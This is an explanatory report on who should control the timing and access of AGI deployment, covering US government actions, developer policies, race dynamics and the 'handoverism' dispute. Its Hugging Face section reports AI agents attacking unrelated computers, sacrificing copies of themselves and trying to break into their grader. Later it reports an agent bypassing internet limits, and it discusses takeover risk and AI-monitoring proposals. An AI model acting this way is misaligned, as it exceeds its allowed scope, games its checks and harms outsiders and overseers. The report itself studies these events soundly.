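# Who should decide how and when AGI is deployed, and the risk of concentrated control

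## The decisions at stake and who holds them now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are working towards such systems. People inside and outside those companies disagree about who should decide when these systems are deployed and who may use them. Much of the disagreement concerns power, because whoever controlled the timing of AGI and access to it would have an unusual advantage over everyone else.

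Deployment means putting a system to use, whether within the company that developed it, with selected customers or with the public. The definition includes internal use because a company can rely heavily on a model that no outsider has used. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few vetted users first and widens it later. Open weights are model parameters (the numbers that training produces) published for anyone to download, run and modify. If the developer keeps the weights private, customers use the model over the internet, and the developer can cut off their access.

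Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. It comes from their consent, a fair procedure or accountability to them. Competence does not confer that right, so a company might judge a model's dangers better than anyone else and still have no right to impose its judgement on people who never agreed to it.

### Why researchers dispute the definition of AGI

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares definitions including the one in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economic work but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most" of it. Expert surveys have often asked about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar than matching skilled people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a well-educated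 adult as the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects all such comparisons on the grounds that people differ too much in schooling, culture and tools for "human-level" to be a fixed standard.

The same system can therefore qualify as AGI on one measure but not on another. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an early OpenAI model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. Researchers at Google DeepMind then proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Accounts differ on how the scheme rates current systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says it places frontier language models on the first rung, "Emerging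 AGI", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says it rates current systems as competent narrow AI and not AGI at all.

The definition of AGI matters to more than specialists. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and a company tends to build its own product's features into the definition it offers. If a law took effect "once AGI exists", those companies would have considerable room to argue about when it applied.

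The "Levels of AGI" scheme does not require a system to be deployed in the real world to count as AGI, since legal, ethical or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. On that view, AGI could exist inside a laboratory well before anyone outside had access to it, and the question of who decides on its deployment would arise as soon as it existed.

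### Five decisions

"Who should decide about AGI?" is really several questions, and an answer to one of them need not be a good answer to the others:

- whether to build the system
- when to release it
- who gets access, and on what terms
- which uses to bar
- who can stop the system, or recall it, once it is in use.

Suppose a company called Halden trains a model that can do most office and laboratory work as well as skilled people. Halden's board decided on its own to build it. A trade ministry sets the month when Halden may start selling the model, and together they choose the first customers, mostly banks and hospitals. After tenants sue, a court forbids landlords to screen applicants with it. A year later, engineers find a dangerous flaw and the ministry orders Halden to switch the model off, but a former employee has already posted the weights online, and nobody can recall those copies.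 Voters could change the release date and the customer list by voting out their government, but they would have no say over what Halden built next or what its staff did with the model in the months before it went on sale.

The division of decisions is similar in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. As of December 2026, it is as follows.

| Decision | Who holds it | How |
|---|---|---|
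| Whether to build | Company | The federal order on frontier models creates no licence to develop |
| When to release | Company, under government pressure | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, on unpublished criteria |
| Who gets access, and on what terms | Company and government | Officials have vetted customers for some of the strongest models |
| Which uses to bar | Company, with courts settling disputes | The Pentagon may exclude a supplier over its limits |
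| Who can stop or recall | Company or government; nobody for open weights | Export controls took two models offline in June 2026 |

AI companies are free to decide what they build. President Donald Trump signed an order on frontier models in June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), and section 3(c) states that nothing in its release provisions authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Any federal check therefore comes after training. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by the blogger thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, argued that government review slows how fast laboratories release models but not how fast they train them, so the gap between what they have internally and what the public can use will widen. The gap need not widen if a company also slows its own training, but that decision is the company's.

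Release is harder to classify. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their capability for cyber operations in classified tests, not on whether they are AGI. The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

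Declining has not been easy. When OpenAI prepared to release its GPT-5.6 model that same month, the government asked it to start with a small group of partners, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which draws on reporting by The Information. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

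The White House disputes this. One of its officials said in a CNBC report, carried by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Yet Lutnick had written publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" its model Fable 5, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Fable 5 was under export controls at the time, so the government had a legal veto over it, and both statements may be true. The denial is less convincing for OpenAI, which was under no such order.

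Until this summer, the companies decided who could use their strongest models. Anthropic picked a handful of partners for its cybersecurity model Mythos, and OpenAI ran a similar consortium. For the GPT-5.6 preview, the government approved access "on a customer by customer basis", according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term model. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to how it is being done. She argues that a governance process has published thresholds, time limits and someone to hold accountable, whereas discretion depends on relationships. Officials have not published how they select the approved organisations.

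She also thinks secrecy on this scale is avoidable, since export rules long set public limits on encryption strength while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The White House finalised its testing framework in August and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An elected government has a better claim to legitimacy than a company, but it weakens that claim when the people affected cannot find out what the rules are.

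A dispute over a developer's limits on the use of its models has reached the courts. Anthropic restricts what its Claude models will do, through contracts and the models' design, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to yield to the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California threw out one of the designations in August as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

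On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation remains in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. A developer can still write its own list of barred uses, but it may lose its defence business and that of any contractor who relies on it.

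The power to stop a system was tested on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

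The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the terms included an agreement by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for future models. The government's power to stop one system therefore gave it influence over when later ones are released.

This power is narrower than it looks because it comes from export law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, was still asking for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The accord that six companies signed with the White House is voluntary and deals with auditors and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives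 dates for these measures running into January 2027. No order can retrieve open weights once copies are on thousands of private machines. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to the policy institute IISD's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

### What sets AGI apart from earlier technologies

Governments have dealt with dangerous technologies before, especially nuclear weapons. AGI would differ from them in three ways that affect who controls it.

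AGI can be copied. A finished model is a file, and although training one is slow and very expensive, a second copy needs only computers to run on. By contrast, each new warhead needs its own fissile material, and each new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. A company with enough computing power could quickly put the equivalent of a large skilled workforce to work. A thief who took the file would have the same model, but chips and electricity limit what either the company or the thief can do with it.

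AGI can replace the people on whom rulers depend. Presidents and dictators need officers to pass on orders, officials to collect taxes and clerks to keep files, and any of these people can refuse, resign, leak or strike. Whoever directed an AGI could get much of this work done without them. But AGI does intellectual work, so a person or a robot would still have to make arrests. Mass surveillance and armed drones, the uses in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, matter so much because software could replace human watchers in one and soldiers in the other.

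AGI may also speed up its own improvement, because AI research is itself intellectual work. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Representative Lori Trahan is redrafting a bill that would require companies to disclose and audit it, according to Lau and colleagues. With most technologies, a leader's advantage shrinks as rivals learn to do the same thing. If AGI improved its successors quickly enough, a lead of a few months might grow instead, and competition would no longer correct a monopoly. How quickly it could do so is uncertain, since even a very capable researcher needs time and computing power to run experiments.

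### The worry, and four answers to it

Control over when AGI is deployed and who has access to it could become control over people. A group that had AGI first could use it privately while everyone else waited, then admit others on its own terms. Businesses, ministries and armies that came to rely on the system could not easily refuse those terms, and if the group no longer needed many human helpers, few people would be in a position to stop it. Sharma and Monalisa, in an opinion article for The Indian Express, already see an early form of this. Voters can remove a government, they argue, but frontier companies make many of their most consequential decisions where citizens can neither see nor influence them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar process in which people hand over important decisions to AI systems, lose meaningful influence,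 and finally lose any realistic way of taking the decisions back. They add that delegation alone does not prove the final outcome, and that each step requires its own argument. The same caution applies when authority passes to a few people who own the AI systems.

There are four main positions on who should decide:

- Developers should, because they know their systems best and can hold one back faster than a legislature can act.
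- National governments should, because they answer to voters and have the legal power to compel a company.
- The public and international bodies should, because AGI would affect people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in the country where the developer is based.
- No central decider should. Access should be wide, so that no company or state has the strongest AI to itself.

Their supporters disagree about legitimacy and about what would happen. They dispute whether a small group with AGI could seize power and keep it. Leaving the decisions to a few executives or officials is reckless if it could, but if it couldn't, the greater danger may be giving everyone a system that nobody can recall. They also disagree about whether those in control could build a surveillance order, in which a small group monitors nearly everyone and rewards or penalizes what they do. Many people believe that China's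 social credit systems already work this way, and the comparison is useful only to the extent that this belief is accurate. Finally, they disagree about which countries and populations would get access. A national government answers to its own citizens, and the order of 12 June based access on nationality.

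## The case for leaving the decisions to AI developers

The case for leaving decisions about AGI to its developers applies to the period before international oversight or democratic governance is in place. Supporters argue that the people who build a system understand it best and can release it in stages, and that they will have to make the decisions anyway because no other institution is ready. Neither Sam Altman nor Dario Amodei argues that companies should have the final say. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman has called for international oversight of powerful AI and Amodei for democratic processes to govern it.

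### Knowledge, staged release and urgency

One argument for leaving the decisions to developers is that they know their models best and their choices affect how dangerous those models are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how the company trains it, how well the company's staff can examine its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Engineers make many of these choices before any outsider knows that the model exists. A regulator can forbid a release, but it needs someone with access to the model to find out what the model does.

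Developers can use their knowledge of a system to release it in stages. A developer that starts with a few users can find faults that laboratory tests miss while the damage is still small, and everyone else gets time to prepare. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in progressively larger versions over nine months because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Altman's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AGI and argues that people and lawmakers can adjust to a series of somewhat stronger systems more easily than to one sudden leap.

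The benefit is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where the same skill can be used for attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software is much less dangerous if the people who maintain the software have it first. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes how AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure during a month that some people called "Black October". He writes that disclosing the flaws was part of an urgent effort to strengthen software security. Anthropic had earlier held back its cybersecurity model Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

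Staged release gives society time to adapt but no say in how the model is deployed. The developer chooses the first users, who gain an advantage over everyone else. The developer can also use the model internally from the first day. Staged release also depends on rivals being slower. If a competitor publishes an equally strong model in the third week, the remaining stages no longer protect anyone.

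Amodei argues that laws take time and that companies should agree on standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, so companies could not have relied on Washington to slow development.

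Some AI safety researchers make a bleaker version of this argument. They would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but none exists, so preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is building AGI when it arrives. They also argue that this small group must not decide what the future looks like. If the Romans had fixed their moral views permanently, slavery might still be legal, and people today may be making mistakes just as bad. The group should therefore do enough to keep anyone from destroying the world with AGI, then return the larger questions to a process in which people can keep changing their minds.

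A group able to stop every other company and government from building dangerous AGI would hold more power than any state has had. The argument's weak point is that it trusts the group to give up that power voluntarily and includes no outside means of forcing it to. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, are said to agree broadly that they should not shape the future to their own preferences. Even if they do agree, their employers, investors and governments can overrule them.

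### OpenAI's founding fear

OpenAI's founders were unwilling to rely on the good character of whoever controlled AGI. Teslo (2026) recounts in *Handing over humanity* that Elon Musk first took an interest in AI to fight the "successionism" of Google's Larry Page, the view that machines may rightly take humanity's place. Musk, Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, partly so that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind would not control AGI alone.

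Two years later the founders had the same quarrel among themselves while negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money. Musk wanted control of the company. In a September 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, reminded Musk of his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever shared that worry, so he objected to a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also questioned Altman's motives, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The emails became public through the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission.

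Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI. Amodei also left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. People who distrusted one developer set up another, which made it less likely that any single developer would control AGI alone but gave each one more competitors to stay ahead of.

### How competition weakens restraint

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if only careful companies pause, the least careful one reaches AGI first. But every company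 can reason this way, and as Sharma and Monalisa put it, each can then regard itself as responsible even though the race as a whole is not.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled such a race, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express applies their model to the United States and China. Two players each choose whether to pause or race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how much harm a loss of control would do, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Depending on these conditions, both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. In other cases, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

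The model is also useful for thinking about companies, because the remedy depends on what each company would do if it trusted the other to pause. Outside inspectors could help if both would then pause, but they could do little if both would race whatever the other did. A larger prize also leaves less room for any agreement.

Rivals can also make a developer's refusal ineffective. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, other companies, including OpenAI, quickly stepped forward, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

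Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward responsible practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that competing on both capabilities and safety is a bad trade if Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low. Amodei is also the only source for the recruitment story. The story is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, but it gives less reason to expect rivals to copy one that delays them by months.

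### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using cybersecurity problems to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The New Indian Express, an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that graded them.

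The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He treats the incident as a warning to the whole industry, since Anthropic and others have had similar, less severe ones. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, thinks the agents followed almost the same path as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, according to Christiano (2026),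 *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

These forecasts are the judgements of two people, but the dates alone weaken the argument that developers should decide because they know the most. A developer may know more than anyone else about a model and still not know enough to control it. METR's investigation also suggests that much of the developer's advantage in knowledge comes from access, which a company could give to others or be required by law to give.

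### Pauses on the companies' own terms

OpenAI responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in part of its training and keeping its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed limits on its internet use, and the company said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

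These decisions support the developers' case because no law required them and no legislature could have acted within days. But OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

Anthropic's main response was a plan for slowing the race, which Amodei proposed in his September essay. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so developers cannot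 carry out the whole plan by themselves.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. These details come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

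Tech Trenches, a blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, among the risks to its business, and it kept selling new models, releasing new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection if they can see the schedule and publish their findings. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them.

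### Conflict of interest and the missing mandate

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that the safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster, and that private companies should not decide alone to develop such systems.

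Senior people at Anthropic did not dispute much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that his personal estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His account of the missing plan carries more weight than his estimate because he is responsible for the work. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

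Jan Leike's case came before Coxon's. Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He then joined Anthropic. Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something is going wrong.

Besides the pressure to release products, developers have another conflict of interest because they influence the rules that would bind them. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard to stop a dangerous training run. The Commerce Secretary would have had to take a detailed case to a single federal court, show an imminent risk and prove that no milder measure would work. Any order would have expired after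 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

Mynavi News reports that in his November essay, Amodei instead proposes that authorities be able to block both the release and the internal training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and that states keep room to set stricter rules. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the wording of any bill that Anthropic supports in Congress will show which one the company holds.

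Even a developer with no financial interest would lack a mandate. In November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models while society deliberates. In comments reported by Common Dreams, he said this would mean taking power away from industry leaders.

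Developers reply that abstaining would not give the public control either. Amodei argues that if careful companies didn't build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would build it instead. He describes Anthropic as a "middle way" between refusing to build and building recklessly. He acknowledges that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, the company still chooses what to include. Brittney Ball (2026) singles out this admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei offers embedded evaluators as a solution to this problem.

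Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Hubinger's assessment that there is no plan yet did not meet that condition, because one could still be found. But only Anthropic can decide when the condition has been met. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a pause of the length now under discussion would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no company or country could do it alone.

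### The dispute over "handoverism"

Late in 2026, critics accused some developers of planning to hand the largest decisions to AI. Handover, or "handoverism", is the view that humanity should let a sufficiently wise AI system direct its future. Teslo heard a version of it from an employee of a large AI company, who did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than extinction. Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. The accusation matters especially to the case for developers, because their claim to decide rests on human judgement, which a company would give up by handing its decisions to AI.

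In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and several remarks by Amodei, including one from February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Wang and Altman had both spoken against a handover that month.

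Amodei called it absurd to say that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, because efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination even if AI made better decisions. He often favours automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but he distinguished these from governing a society. Castro reports that he also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building the same products.

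The evidence that Amodei personally favours handover is thin. Zvi, who often criticises Anthropic, found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements and doubted that the 2023 slide had gone through full corporate approval. Amodei's remark about life-critical decisions fits his distinction between tasks and government, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still considers it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Many of the executives who criticise Anthropic also compete with it.

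Human control could erode even if every executive opposed handover. Dean Ball, speaking for himself and not OpenAI, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Its managers would only slow it down, so they would have a strong incentive to step back, and competition would push other companies to do the same. He calls the expectation that human primacy will end this way the "silent consensus". Leike rejects that outcome, and so does the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems so that people stay in charge. Zvi argues that Barak's approach works only if something limits how fast AI improves, and that Barak has no good method for imposing such a limit. Zvi concludes that no AI company has a workable alternative to handover apart from not building superintelligence.

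Developers face this choice first in AI research. Amodei says that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. According to The Straits Times, however, the company said in its stock-market filing that each new Claude model directly accelerates work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve its successor, while Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days.

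## The case for national governments

A company that wants to slow down has to worry about rivals that don't. A government can remove that worry within its own borders by holding every company to the same rule. If American law imposed the waiting period that Amodei proposes, no developer would fall behind another American company by observing it.

Governments can also enforce their decisions. Only a state's police, courts and soldiers may lawfully use force to make people obey. Inspectors can search a data centre, and prosecutors can charge an executive who lies to them. A company's promises have no such backing, and Anthropic broke no law when it dropped its promise to pause.

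In a democracy, voters can also remove the government. Only shareholders can vote on who runs Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of those votes.

Much of this argument applies to any state, democratic or not. China's government can also bind every company on its territory and enforce its orders, so a democracy's better claim comes from its voters. But voters can hold their government to account only if they know what it is doing, and they vote only every few years. A secret AGI programme could succeed before they heard of it. The monopoly on force also makes a government more dangerous than a company if it controls AGI, because a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would already command an army.

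### Regulation, approval or a national project

National control can mean regulation, a power to approve or block releases, or a single national project. Under regulation, the imaginary company Halden can release its model when it likes, but it has to follow published rules on testing, security and reporting, and it pays a fine if it breaks them. Under a power of approval, Halden can't release the model until officials agree. In a national project, the government directs the training itself, perhaps with Halden's engineers and chips, and decides what to do with the result.

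Regulators usually impose fines after the harm is done. That may be enough for a model that gives poor financial advice, but not for one that helps somebody make a biological weapon. A government with the power of approval can check a model before it is deployed, as aviation authorities do with new aircraft. This requires officials who can judge a frontier model, and they could grant or withhold approval as a favour. If the same government buys models for its army, it has a reason to be lenient with a helpful supplier and strict with an uncooperative one.

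A national project gives the government the most control, but its builders and inspectors work for the same people. This removes a check that would exist under regulation or approval, where a company builds the system, officials inspect it, and each has some reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### What governments can do now

The European Union has the strongest formal powers, which its member states have pooled. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce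 serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop an American company from training the model or using it in the United States. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered the uses that the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed.

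In the United States, the binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

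The main new federal instrument is the accord that Trump and six companies (Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, and to try to keep those systems from hacking other people's computers, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Signing was voluntary, and the agreement appears to have no legal force.

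Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The administration now officially calls all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not limit the group to systems far beyond human ability. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing released at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, and that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

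According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the task force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play and is also expected to examine how companies report breaches and other incidents. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he will weigh any restraint against the race with China.

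The US government has weaker formal powers than the EU, yet it has intervened more forcefully. In June it used an export order to take two of Anthropic's models offline, and it slowed the release of GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. These episodes support the claim that a government can act fast and make companies obey. They are much weaker evidence that government control is accountable, because officials relied on a law written for another purpose in the first case and on private pressure in the second.

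### A single national project

In November 2024 the first recommendation in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. The program would have multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority in the defence supply system. It would have funded these companies but left them in private hands. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected at the time that the report gave little evidence that China's government was itself racing to AGI.

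A year later, on 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His executive order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is scientific research. It directs the Department of Energy to join federal supercomputers and research data in one platform, where scientists can train specialised models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that signed up as partners. They continued to build and sell their own frontier models, so the Genesis Mission is not the project the commission asked for.

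The usual argument for going further is that one well-guarded project could pool the country's chips and talent, protect the model weights from theft and stop American companies from racing one another. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, warns that such a bid for monopoly would invite sabotage. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

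Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that China's leaders would have a reason to stop an American AGI project whether or not it succeeded. If it succeeded, China would be at the mercy of whoever controlled the system, and if the Americans lost control of it, China would suffer along with everyone else. China could begin by spying on the project, then use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and in the extreme case bomb its data centres. A project of that size could not stay secret, because its buildings and power supply would be visible from space. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

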